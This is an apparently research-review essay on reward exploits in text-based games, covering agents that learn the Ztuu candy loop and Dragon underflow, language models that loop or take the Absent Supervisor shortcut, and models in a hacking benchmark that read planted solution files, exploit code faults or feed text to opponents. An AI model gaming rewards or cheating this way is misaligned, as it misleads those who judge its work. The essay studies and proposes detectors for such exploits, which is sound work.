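In the same paper, Yao and colleagues used a hash function to replace every game text and command with a numeric code. The same text always gets the same code, but two texts that differ by a single word get unrelated codes. The agent could therefore recognize a situation it had seen before, but it couldn't tell that the situation involved a lamp or a troll, or that "take lamp" and "take sword" have anything in common. They trained this agent, like the normal one, three times on each game, for 100,000 steps per run.

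| Version of DRRN | Average normalized score | Average of best scores | Pentari (out of 70) | Zork I (out of 350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.21 | 0.38 | 26.5 | 39.4 |
| Location name only | 0.12 | 0.35 | 21.7 | 29.0 |
| Random codes | 0.25 | 0.39 | 51.9 | 35.5 |

The agent with random codes scored higher on average than the agent that read the text, but I wouldn't make much of the difference because most of it comes from Pentari. Without that game, both averages are about 0.20. Yao and colleagues also ran one trial per game with a different random seed in each episode, and both agents averaged about 0.17. I would call the result a draw, which is still remarkable for an agent that can't read. Yao and colleagues conclude that DRRN can do as well by memorizing the values of situations and commands as by using the language.

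This helps to explain why an agent will repeat an absurd command. A human player would understand from the reply "But it isn't there now" that the attempt to take the candy bar had failed, but an agent that treats the text as a label learns only that another point follows it. Such an agent can learn a loop especially easily, since it only has to recognize a situation it has already been in.

The experiment does not show that agents exploit games because they can't read. Its 12 games did not include Ztuu. They did include Dragon, but both agents averaged −5.0 there, with a best score of 7 for the agent with random codes and 6 for the normal agent, so neither found the underflow. The results in Ztuu even suggest the opposite. The agents that found the candy loop scored about four times as much as DRRN. They relate the words of a command to the objects in the text, which may have helped them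 find more commands that take a candy bar. Testing whether understanding the text prevents exploits would require training agents with and without readable text on a game with a known exploit.

### How replay and imitation reinforce an exploit

Agents learn from a memory of past play. Rewards in text-based games are rare, so most methods sample successes from that memory more often than failures. This speeds up learning in general, but it also teaches the agent exploits faster, because an exploit looks like a very successful game.

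According to Guo and colleagues, earlier work sampled individual steps more often if they had earned points. In the printed game of Ztuu, 88 of the 100 commands earned points, so nearly the whole game would get priority. This method could also encourage zero-sum loops, because an agent that trains on gains more often than losses will probably learn about the gains first. In the printed game of Zork I, 15 commands earned points, but eight of them only won back points that the agent had just lost by taking a treasure out of the case.

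Guo and colleagues prioritize whole games instead, because a good game can require steps that earn nothing or even lose points. They keep a running average of recent scores and sample more often from games that beat it. In Ztuu, the first games with a few candy points would beat the average and be sampled more often. As the agent's scores improved, the average would rise, and only games with even more candy points would still beat it. The method would therefore keep pushing the agent to start the loop sooner and interrupt it less.

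XTX, from Tuyls and colleagues, goes further by drawing half of the steps that train its exploration policy from games that reached the highest score so far. After the first game with 127 points in Dragon, half of this training would come from games that used the bug. XTX also learns to imitate ten sampled games, going through them 40 times at each update. If seven of the ten contain the bug, the agent trains on examples of it 280 times before it samples again.

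Q-learning replays a step to correct an estimate, so an agent that replays a useless command often enough should learn that it is useless. Imitation, by contrast, copies the command whether or not it earned anything. To address this, Tuyls and colleagues prefer the shortest game among those with the same score, reasoning that shorter games contain fewer meaningless commands, such as picking up a sword and dropping it again. This should remove many empty and zero-sum loops, but not positive-reward loops, because every extra round raises the score.

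Nobody appears to have published results for XTX on Ztuu, but XTX's rules suggest that its games could keep getting longer. Longer games would contain more candy points, so XTX would favour them when it samples. Its step limit grows with the longest game in the sample, so each update could raise the limit by another 50 commands, from 50 to 100, then 150 and so on. The score could grow with the limit until training ended.

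These methods can only reinforce an exploit after the agent has come across it. It's unclear how much they contributed in the two known cases. Guo and colleagues don't report results for their agents without prioritized games, and the candy loop is so rewarding that ordinary Q-learning might have settled on it anyway. The evidence for imitation's role in Dragon is stronger, because we can compare agents with and without it.

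### Does stronger exploration find more exploits?

It seems natural that an agent that explores more will find more bugs. The results from Tuyls and colleagues give this idea only partial support. Their agents explore in different ways, and the best way to explore in Dragon was not the best in Zork I:

| Agent | How it explores | Best score in Dragon (maximum 25) | Best score in Zork I (maximum 350) |
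|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | Mostly types commands with high Q-values | 8.0 | 55.0 |
| INV-DY | As DRRN, plus a bonus for unfamiliar commands | 8.7 | 105.0 |
| XTX-Uniform | Imitates past games, then types random valid commands | 126.0 | 52.3 |
| XTX | Imitates past games, then explores like INV-DY | 127.0 | 152.7 |

Stronger exploration, in the form of a bonus for trying new things, did almost nothing to help an agent find the underflow bug in Dragon. INV-DY's bonus nearly doubled the best score in Zork I but added less than a point in Dragon. XTX-Uniform, which shares XTX's imitation phase but explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, found the bug even though it did slightly worse than DRRN in Zork I.

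The runs by Yao and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained four agents, including an early version of INV-DY, on Dragon three times each, and the highest average best score for any agent was 8. Counting the nine runs of DRRN, INV-DY and RC-DQN by Tuyls and colleagues, 21 runs had no imitation phase, and none of them found the bug. Some of those runs were much shorter than XTX's, but DRRN had the same number of training commands as XTX.

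How the imitation phase leads to the bug is less clear. If the score has to fall to −128 before it wraps round, imitating high-scoring games should steer the agent away from the bug. Perhaps imitation takes the agent to a part of the game where it can lose points quickly, or perhaps the cause is the longer episodes, since XTX always allows at least 50 commands of exploration. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

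Better exploration may have helped XTX keep the points it gained more than it helped XTX find the bug. XTX-Uniform's best score in Dragon is almost as high as XTX's, but its average score is less than half of XTX's. This is probably because random commands lose more points after the jump than commands with high Q-values.

Ztuu is another counterexample to the simple version of the claim. Guo and colleagues' agents, which explore only by occasionally typing a random command, found the candy loop within 100,000 commands. HEX-RL did not, despite its bonus for learning new facts. The candy counter is a few moves from the start and several commands work there, so an agent doesn't need to explore well to find the loop. The Dragon bug seems to be much harder to reach, and whether an agent found it depended on the ability to return to an earlier point.

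## Do language-model agents exploit text-based games in the same way?

DRRN and similar agents learn about a game only by playing it. A large language model is a neural network already trained to predict text on an enormous collection of writing, so it can recognise a lantern as a source of light, and its training text may even include a walkthrough of the game. It can also play a game without further training.

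A language model that hasn't been trained on a game's score may repeat commands, but it didn't learn to do so from the score. A model that is trained on the score can learn a loop much as DRRN does. A model with access to the game's files can read the answer or look for faults in the code, which DRRN can't do.

### Untrained models on Jericho games

Cui and colleagues ran 34 language models on the 54 Jericho games in their suite, with 100 commands per game. The prompt tells the model to finish the game with the highest score and to reply with one short phrase per turn, but doesn't list the valid commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average normalized score, 13.4%, though from a single run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 12.5%, GPT-4o 5.6% and the small Llama 3.1 8B 2.3%. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones.

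DRRN's average of 10.7% is in the same range, but it comes from a different set of games. DRRN had also been trained on each game and chose from the list of valid actions, while the language models had to write their own commands.

In Zork I, several models kept repeating failed commands or cycling between the same locations. Many of the stronger models did so too, even though Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that the models had seen transcripts of the game in training. Some spent a long time trying to open a door after finding another way in. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, weaker models got stuck repeating actions, and some restarted the game over and over. Cui and colleagues don't count these behaviours, so it's unclear whether language models repeat themselves more or less often than trained agents do.

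Unlike DRRN, the language models had the whole game so far in their input, including every failed attempt, so these loops can't come from a lack of memory. Cui and colleagues think the models fail to draw general lessons from repeated failures and lose track of relevant details as the transcript grows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a further handicap because its written reasoning was deleted after each turn, and its later reasoning sometimes contradicted its earlier reasoning. Language models also tend to continue patterns in their input, so a transcript full of the same command may make another repetition more likely.

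Zhang and Long (2025), in *Learning to Play Like Humans*, tested whether better notes would help. Their agent keeps a map of places and objects, a list of verbs and objects that have worked, and short written lessons that it adds whenever the score changes. The notes carry over from one game to the next, so the agent can improve without any change to the language model that picks the commands. Each model played each game ten times, with 250 commands per game. The last row of the table below is a calculation from the scores above it, and the DRRN figures come from earlier work:

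| Game | Stated maximum | DRRN | Qwen2.5-14B without notes | Qwen2.5-14B with notes | o3-mini with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 360 | 197.8 | 36 | 72 | 50 |
| Zork I | 350 | 32.6 | 9 | 39.7 | 33.8 |
| Zork III | 7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Spellbreaker | 600 | 37.8 | 25 | 41.7 | 47.5 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| Balances | 51 | 10 | 8.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Omniquest | 50 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
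| Gold | 100 | 0 | 2.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Dragon | 25 | −3.5 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Average normalized score | | 11.7% | 8.0% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

With notes, the language models do about as well as DRRN overall, but they do well in different games. DRRN gets more than half of the points in Detective, and the language models do best in Zork III, where 3 points are 43% of the maximum. The scores with notes cover only the last three of the ten games, after the agent has had time to learn.

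The notes also give a rough idea of how much wasted commands lower the models' scores. In Zork I, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 9 points without notes and 26.6 with only the list of verbs and objects that had worked. Zhang and Long attribute this gain to fewer wasted commands. When the model instead chose from Jericho's list of valid commands, it averaged 14.5, perhaps because a valid command may not help the player make progress.

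### Has a language model found the candy loop or the underflow?

Neither of these papers describes a language model using the exploit in Ztuu or Dragon, but neither is much of a test. Zhang and Long's nine games don't include Ztuu. In Dragon, none of their models scored more than 1 point, so none triggered the underflow. However, each version of each model typed at most 2,500 commands there, while XTX had 800,000 to train on.

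Cui and colleagues included both Ztuu and Dragon, but they analyzed Jericho transcripts in detail only for Zork I. Their average scores aren't enough to tell whether models exploited the other two games. A score of 99 in Ztuu would add 1.8 percentage points to an average over 54 games. Half of the 34 models averaged less than that, so they can't have collected 99 candy points every time, but the better models could have done so without their averages looking unusual. A score of 127 in Dragon would add 9.4 points, or 1.9 if the evaluators capped each game at 100%.

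A language model might not get stuck in the candy loop, because it can understand the reply "But it isn't there now" and might give up on the candy bar. But an agent that keeps notes, like Zhang and Long's, might well learn the loop. In Zork I, their agent discovered that taking an egg from a tree earned 5 points, wrote this down, and fetched the egg at the start of every later game. In Ztuu it would presumably write down that taking a candy bar earns a point, and the notes would then play the role of DRRN's Q-values.

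### Boat Race as a text game

A game with a known loop is a better test. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. The model receives a grid of characters in which "A" marks its position, and it replies with "up", "down", "left" or "right". Apart from lacking a story, the set-up resembles interactive fiction.

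Each environment calculates an observed reward, which is the agent's score, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer really wanted. In five of the nine environments the two can differ:

- In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps.
- In Absent Supervisor, there is a shortcut that the agent should never take, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present.
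- In Tomato Watering, the agent can water the plants or use a bucket that makes them all look watered.
- In Safe Interruptibility, a tile on the route may shut the agent down, and the designer wants the agent not to resist.
- In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of the way without doing anything irreversible.

Çağatan and Zhao tested four models without training, over 100 episodes of up to 50 moves. To keep the models from recognising the environments, they left the goal, the rewards and the safety rules out of the prompt. The table shows the average observed reward followed by the hidden reward:

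| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |
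| Sokoban | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |

GPT-5-mini found the loop in Boat Race. In an episode that Çağatan and Zhao reproduce, it kept stepping onto an arrow tile and off again after step 36. Its written reasoning at steps 39 and 40 includes a description of this back-and-forth movement, which it then repeated. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps instead.

The averages for Boat Race don't show the exploit, because all four models have a higher hidden reward than observed reward. GPT-5-mini usually seems to have made some progress around the track before getting stuck, since its hidden reward was 12.7 and an agent that only loops has a hidden reward near zero. Çağatan and Zhao also describe Qwen3-235B-Instruct's behaviour as a clear exploit, which is hard to reconcile with its observed reward of −19.9, because an agent that loses points on both measures is just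 playing badly.

In Absent Supervisor, every model's observed reward is well above its hidden reward. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so this gap doesn't show that they were taking advantage of the supervisor's absence. The simplest explanation is that they didn't know about the penalty, since the prompt didn't mention one.

A good hidden reward can be just as misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 in Safe Interruptibility because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked straight onto it.

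Misunderstanding the goal seems to explain much of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's failure in Boat Race. When Çağatan and Zhao told the model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They nevertheless conclude that an unclear prompt isn't the main problem, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.4 without being told the goal. Extra reasoning may also help. GPT-5-mini reached 21.2 at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 12.7 at the default.

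### What reinforcement learning adds

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four versions of Qwen2.5 on the observed reward in four of the environments. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the largest has 14 billion. Before training, all four played very badly. After training, they had learned the shortcut in Absent Supervisor and the back-and-forth loop in Boat Race. For the two larger models, the approximate results were:

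| Environment and model | Observed / hidden before training | Observed / hidden after training |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 / −23 | 22 / 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 / −29 | 22 / 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 / −56 | 25 / 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 / −63 | 40 / 25 |

The third row covers only two of the three training runs because the other one stalled. The runs with the 14-billion-parameter model in these two environments stopped before the results had fully settled.

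Hidden reward was higher after training than before in every row of this table, although Çağatan and Zhao write that training fails to improve it and can make it worse. Observed reward rose much more, which created the gap between the two. In Boat Race, the models stopped losing points on both measures but never learned to complete laps.

The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), doesn't estimate the value of each command as Q-learning does. It plays a group of episodes from the same start, here four, and compares their total rewards. In its standard form, episode $i$ with total reward $R_i$ gets the weight

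$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. Training makes the commands in an episode more likely if this weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose that the model uses the loop in three episodes and earns 22 points in each, while in the fourth it tries to go around the track, gets lost and ends on −5. The average is 15.25 and the standard deviation is about 11.7. The three loop episodes each get a weight of about +0.6 and the failed lap gets −1.7, so the model becomes less likely to try another lap. Once the model uses the loop in all four episodes and earns the same total in each, every weight is zero and it learns nothing more from comparing them.

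This fits Çağatan and Zhao's explanation that a language model can read the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward. It finds a rewarding strategy almost at once and settles on it before trying the one the designer wanted. DRRN needs luck to find its first reward, so it gets there later and keeps exploring for longer.

However, I don't think a lack of exploration fully explains this behavior. In the tests without training, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24 points of observed reward, only about 2 more than the trained models earned from the loop, so even a model that discovered laps would gain little by switching to them. Similarly, the candy loop in Ztuu is worth nearly as much to the agent as expert play under a limit of 100 commands. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more than the safe path when the supervisor is away, and further exploration would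 only confirm this.

The other two environments have no separate hidden reward. In Distributional Shift, which changes the layout between training and testing, all four models learned to do well. In Island Navigation, most models learned to walk into the water and end the episode. The agent loses a point for every step, so drowning quickly loses fewer points than wandering around without finding the goal. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal, but the other runs of that size didn't reach it reliably.

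### Attempts to stop the lock-in

Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to the training, and none of them reliably solved the problem:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters | The loop in Boat Race and the gap in Absent Supervisor remained |
| Credit for single moves instead of whole episodes | No change in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation |
| A prompt that encourages exploration | More exploration at first in Absent Supervisor, then the same shortcut |
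| A history of 10 steps instead of 2 | The same shortcut |
| A small bonus for varied output (entropy coefficient 0.01) | The same strategies as before |
| A larger bonus for varied output (0.1) | Incoherent text and large negative rewards |

GiGPO gives credit to single moves by comparing moves made from the same position in different episodes. This could help most in Boat Race, where GRPO gives an agent that completes most of a lap much the same credit as one that loops from the start. But the published comparison covers only Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, so it doesn't rule out a benefit in Boat Race.

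The longer history was meant to help the model detect its own repetition, but it failed. This is consistent with the behaviour of GPT-5-mini, which detected that it was going back and forth but continued, and with the loops in Zork I. None of these changes altered the reward. If a loop earns nearly as much as a lap, a model that explores more or remembers more still gains little reward by leaving the loop.

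Training with the larger entropy bonus, which had a coefficient of 0.1, left the model unable to produce coherent text. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and rewarding high entropy is a standard way to keep a model from settling too early. In Boat Race, by contrast, a looping model still writes sensible sentences and picks valid moves, so a check for garbled output would not detect the loop.

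### Tampering with the software around a game

Language models increasingly have access to files and tools, which gives them other ways to win a game. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, which tests whether models use them in 21 text-based games, including Wordle, Tower of Hanoi, Battleship and several negotiation games. While playing, the model can use a simulated file system in which the researchers have planted opportunities to cheat.

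A program sits between the model and the game and checks every action against a fixed list of hacks, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the model cheated. In the main test, 12 models each played five series of three games in each setting. A series counts as hacked if the model used a planted opportunity at least once.

| Planted opportunity | What counts as a hack | Average share of series hacked | Range across models |
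|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden file with the solution | Opening the file | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| A fault in the game's code | Using the fault | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | Opening the file | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| A file that feeds text to the opponent | Writing to the file | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The average hack rate across all four types was 17.2%. Model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but a low average doesn't mean that a model avoids every type of hack. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file, but it used a planted fault in 28% of series. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for using planted faults (8%) and the highest for feeding text to the opponent (31.4%). The rates are imprecise because each model played only 25 series with a planted fault.

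The planted faults are the closest match to Ztuu and Dragon because they change what the game itself allows, and models used them more than any other type. But the models find them quite differently. Guo and colleagues' agents came across the candy loop by trying commands and receiving points, whereas the language models could read the game's source code. In several transcripts that Roth and colleagues print, a model describes the fault and announces a plan to exploit it without many attempts and before earning anything from it.

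Roth and colleagues also studied what makes hacking more likely in five of the models. Most of them hacked more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. Instructing the models not to hack reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Telling them that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under this kind of pressure.

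Some of these hacks may be innocent. The prompt includes permission to use the file system, and the Wordle prompt has no rule against reading other files. Opening the solution file counts as a hack, but Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open it out of curiosity or by mistake. When the file's location was in the prompt, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it every time, but they never opened it when they had to search for it. The evidence of deliberate cheating is stronger where a model writes that it is about to cheat, as o3 does in a game of Tower of Hanoi.

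The resemblance is also stronger when a model repeats a hack. In one experiment, three models played series of ten Wordle games with the full record of earlier games in view. They often needed several games to find the solution file, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this addictive, though a more ordinary explanation is that the models could see in the record where the file was and that opening it had helped. The behavior is much like a learned loop, except that the model's weights haven't changed and the habit should disappear when the record is removed.

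## How can exploits and loops be detected?

The easiest way to find an exploit is to compare two numbers in a published table. The methods that take the most work or money are building special test games and paying for a language model to read every transcript. Researchers working on text-based games have already read transcripts, marked checkpoints and planted exploits. The step-limit test and the loop detector below follow from the earlier analysis of loops, and nobody appears to have published results from using either to find exploits in these games.

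### Comparing the score with the maximum

If an agent scores more than the game's stated maximum, either the maximum is wrong or the agent has earned points that the game's author didn't intend. XTX, for example, averaged 96.7 in Dragon, a 25-point game. But this check misses the candy loop in Ztuu, where the reported averages of 85.4 and 79.1 are below the maximum of 100.

This is largely because of the step limit. In the printed game of Ztuu, the agent has 13 points after nine commands. If it used two of the remaining 91 commands to relight the lantern and earned a point with each of the others, its final score would be 102. Even an agent that exploited the loop almost perfectly would only just exceed the maximum score.

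Researchers can make the check stricter with almost no extra work by applying it to single games and single commands as well as averages. If an agent scored 127 in one of ten games of Dragon and 0 in the rest, its average would be 12.7, which looks normal. A single command also shouldn't earn more than the game's maximum score. If Dragon's score does wrap round, the resulting reward of 255 would fail this check the first time it happened.

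Guo and colleagues also list the score that each walkthrough reaches in its first 100 commands, which is a fairer reference for an agent with the same limit. It doesn't help with Ztuu, where the walkthrough has all 100 points by then. In Zork III, it would wrongly flag MPRC-DQN, which averaged 3.63 points compared with the walkthrough's 3, because the walkthrough spends those commands exploring and collects more points later.

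Another option is to look for sudden improvements over earlier agents. In Guo and colleagues' results, the largest is on Ztuu, where MPRC-DQN scored 64 percentage points above the best earlier agent. The second largest, 45 points, is on Zork III, which has no known exploit. A large jump is therefore a good reason to read the transcript, but it doesn't prove that the agent found an exploit.

### Reading transcripts

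Anyone who reads the printed game of Ztuu will easily see the candy loop. Reading also reveals loops that don't raise the score, such as the one involving the canary in Zork I.

Reading transcripts takes a lot of time. Each of Guo and colleagues' agents played roughly 1,000 full-length games of Ztuu, and the paper prints one. One transcript is enough to reveal an exploit that the agent uses in nearly every game. If the exploit occurs in one game in 100, a researcher would have to read about 300 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Starting with the highest-scoring games is better, since a successful exploit raises the score.

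Counting how often commands earn points can also help. In the printed game of Ztuu, 88 of 100 commands earned points, although the walkthrough earns a reward only about once every five commands. The count has to be compared with the usual rate for the same game, because some games give rewards often. In Detective, 22 of the agent's first 37 commands earned points, all for picking things up or reaching new places. Each of those rewards came with a different reply, whereas in Ztuu the agent earned 61 points from commands that got the reply "But it isn't there now".

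Transcripts are also the main evidence about why language models get stuck. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 25 Infocom games and looked for common causes of failure. Some models went round in circles, and models repeated earlier actions more often as the transcript grew. In Wishbringer, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed. Scores alone would make these failures all look like low ability. But the input in these games can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so it isn't practical to read many transcripts in full.

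### Raising the step limit

A positive-reward loop pays for as long as the episode lasts, while a game has a limited number of intended points. If a trained agent plays on past its usual limit, a score that comes from a loop should keep rising and a score that comes from progress should level off. With $S(T)$ as the average score under a limit of $T$ commands, the points gained per extra command are

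$$\frac{S(2T)-S(T)}{T}$$

In Ztuu, doubling the limit to 200 commands would raise the looping agent's score to about 194 points, a gain of 0.95 per extra command, while a player who follows the walkthrough would gain nothing. An agent that plays slowly but as intended may also gain points from a longer limit, but its gains must stop at the maximum score.

A score of 194 out of 100 would also fail the maximum-score check, so a longer command limit can expose a loop that this check missed. The limit may have to be very long, though, because a loop that gives one point every ten commands in a 350-point game could take up to 3,500 commands to exceed the maximum. The agents in Ztuu wouldn't need retraining for this test because their input doesn't include the number of commands left.

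Phan and colleagues ran a similar comparison for a different purpose. They raised their limit from 500 to 800 steps for five models to see whether longer games were worthwhile. Their progress measure counts each checkpoint once, while their harm score adds up every harmful action, including repeated ones. These are the results without hints:

| Model | Progress, 500 steps | Progress, 800 steps | Harm, 500 steps | Harm, 800 steps |
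|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 41.2% | 17.2 | 26.2 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 35.7% | 18.7 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 25.4% | 15.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 27.4% | 16.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.9% | 21.1% | 12.0 | 17.6 |

When the step limit rose by 60%, progress averaged over the five models rose by 14% and harm by 70%. Harm isn't a reward here, so this isn't an exploit, but it shows that a running total such as harm can grow much more with extra steps than a count of milestones such as progress.

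The test would miss the Dragon exploit, which produces only one jump. It could also miss a loop that runs out, as would happen if the lantern in Ztuu worked only a few more times.

### A loop detector

A program can also look for loops while the agent plays. It needs a way to recognise a situation, such as a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from everything that matters in the game except the score and the move count. For each episode, the procedure is:

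1. Store the fingerprint of the opening situation, with the score and the command number.
2. After every command, compute the new fingerprint and look it up in the record.
3. If the fingerprint is new, store it with the current score and command number.
4. If it is already in the record, treat the commands since the last visit as a loop. Subtract the stored score from the current score to get the loop's total reward.
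5. Flag the loop if the total is positive. If the total is zero, label the loop zero-sum if any of its commands changed the score, and empty otherwise.
6. Replace the stored score and command number with the current ones, and continue.

The table below applies this to commands 28 to 37 of the printed Ztuu game. Here the fingerprint covers the player's location, the position of every object and whether the lantern is on. In situation A, the player is at the souvenir stand with the lantern on, and the Baby Rune bar and the sword are on the floor. Situation B is the same except that the lantern is off and it is dark. Just before command 28, the game is in situation A and the score is 31.

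| Command | What the agent typed | Score afterwards | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | "take implementeers from baby" | 32 | A | Loop of one command, +1: flag |
| 29 | "lower sword" | 32 | A | Loop of one command, 0: empty |
| 30 | "take implementeers from baby" | 33 | A | Loop of one command, +1: flag |
| 31 | "take implementeers from baby" | 34 | A | Loop of one command, +1: flag |
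| 32 | "take implementeers from baby" | 35 | A | Loop of one command, +1: flag |
| 33 | "take implementeers from baby" | 36 | A | Loop of one command, +1: flag |
| 34 | "take implementeers from baby" | 37 | A | Loop of one command, +1: flag |
| 35 | "lower baby" | 38 | B | New situation |
| 36 | "hit brass" | 38 | A | Loop of two commands, +1: flag |
| 37 | "take implementeers from baby" | 39 | A | Loop of one command, +1: flag |

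The detector raises its first flag at command 28 and finds eight positive-reward loops in ten commands. These loops account for all 8 points the agent earned. The detector also handles the lantern correctly, because relighting it completes a two-command loop that began with picking up and dropping the Baby Rune. In Zork I, the same procedure would label the canary loop as zero-sum and the walk between the kitchen and the living room as empty.

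### What Jericho provides for the detector

Most of what this program needs is already in Jericho:

| Function | What it returns | Use in a loop detector |
|---|---|---|
| `get_world_state_hash` | A code computed from the game's object tree | A ready-made fingerprint |
| `get_world_objects` | Every object in the game and how it relates to the others | Material for a custom fingerprint |
| `get_state` | The game's full memory, including the random number generator | Restoring a situation to test a loop |
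| `get_score` | The current score | Calculating a loop's total reward |
| `get_moves` | The number of moves so far | Measuring a loop's length |

The object tree records where everything in the game is, with each location containing the objects there and the player containing the objects they are carrying. According to Jericho's documentation page *Object Tree*, each object also has attributes, such as whether a window is open, and numerical properties. The page recommends using the ready-made code to recognise when an agent has returned to an earlier state. In its example, the player goes north from the start of Zork I, then west back to the start, and the code returns to its original value.

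Researchers have also used fingerprints to help agents play. *Revisiting the Roles of “Text” in Text Games* (2022) describes one that combines the current location with the latest descriptions of all locations. DRRN receives it as an extra input, which helps when an important fact, such as where the lantern is, appeared only in earlier text. This fingerprint doesn't need access to the game's memory, so it could also work for games that Jericho doesn't support.

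### Missed loops and false alarms

The hard part is deciding what to include in the fingerprint, because the detector will miss loops if it contains too much. For example, a move counter never returns to an earlier value, so a fingerprint that includes it can never match an earlier one. The full memory from `get_state` is a poor fingerprint for this reason.

The lantern in Ztuu causes a similar problem. If the fingerprint included how much longer the lantern will last, it would change after almost every command, and the best chance of a match would come when the agent relights the lantern. The agent does this at the souvenir stand after commands 35 and 74. The Baby Rune and the sword are on the floor the first time, but by the second time the player is carrying both and a different candy bar is on the floor. The detector would therefore probably not find a single loop in the game, even though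 the agent earned 86 points at the candy counter. Whether Jericho's ready-made code has this problem depends on where Ztuu stores the countdown and whether the code covers it.

Characters that move on their own can also hide a loop. In Zork I, a thief wanders around the map, so the object tree can change even when the player does nothing important. Jericho's "clean" version of the tree disconnects objects like the thief.

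If the fingerprint leaves out too much of the game state, the detector will raise false alarms. Hausknecht and colleagues note that the object tree omits changes that a game stores only in global variables. If Zork I records one-off rewards only in those variables, entering the kitchen and going back outside would look like a loop worth 10 points.

Fights cause a different kind of false alarm. Guo and colleagues point out that a player who repeatedly attacks a troll needs to know the effect of the last blow before deciding whether to attack again. If the fingerprint leaves out the troll's injuries, every blow that doesn't kill it will look like an empty loop, even though the player is winning. In a game that gives points for each hit, the fight would look like a positive-reward loop until the troll died.

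A replay can settle most of these cases. The program restores the situation at the start of the suspected loop, enters the same commands 20 or 30 times and records the score. The kitchen would give no more points and the troll would eventually die, but the candy bars would keep giving points. A replay could still stop early if the lantern went out, so the program should report how many times the loop gave points before it stopped.

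The detector isn't designed to catch exploits like the one in Dragon. It might flag the jump in score if the agent was losing points in a loop when the score wrapped round, but checking individual rewards is simpler and more reliable.

### Measuring progress separately from the score

If researchers have a separate measure of progress, they can look for points that the agent earned without advancing. Phan and colleagues use checkpoints, which are puzzles and milestones that a player must complete to finish the game. They measure an agent's progress as the highest percentage of checkpoints it has completed at any point. Each checkpoint counts only once, so an agent can't raise its progress with a loop.

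Phan and colleagues introduced this measure because they consider game scores a weak proxy for progress, not because of exploits. Game authors often used points to reward exploration or to encourage people to play again. The Witness, a detective story, has as many as 30 endings. Players can finish it or Moonmist without earning the maximum score, so a score can understate progress as well as overstate it.

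Neither Ztuu nor Dragon is among the 25 games, so there are no checkpoint results for the two known exploits. Even a crude measure, such as counting new locations, would probably have exposed the Ztuu loop. The agent reaches its last new location at command 6, when it has 5 points, and earns the other 94 without leaving the souvenir stand. Eight of those points are for unmasking the salesman, which is real progress, so scoring in one place isn't proof of an exploit. But another 86 points in the same room would be hard to explain without one. An exploit would be just as obvious in Dragon if an agent scored 127 after completing only a few checkpoints.

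The main drawback is that someone has to choose and label the checkpoints for every game. Jericho's walkthroughs can reduce this work, since a program can replay one and record the situation after each reward. However, a checkpoint shouldn't require the agent's situation to match the recorded one exactly, because an agent that solved the same puzzle but dropped its sword along the way would get no credit. Simple conditions, such as "the salesman is gone" or "the player has reached the theatre", would work better.

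Checkpoints don't always measure progress accurately. If a bug lets the agent skip a puzzle and still reach the next checkpoint, the agent gets credit for progress made in a way the game's author didn't intend. An agent can also take a legitimate route that the person who chose the checkpoints didn't think of.

### Hidden rewards and planted exploits

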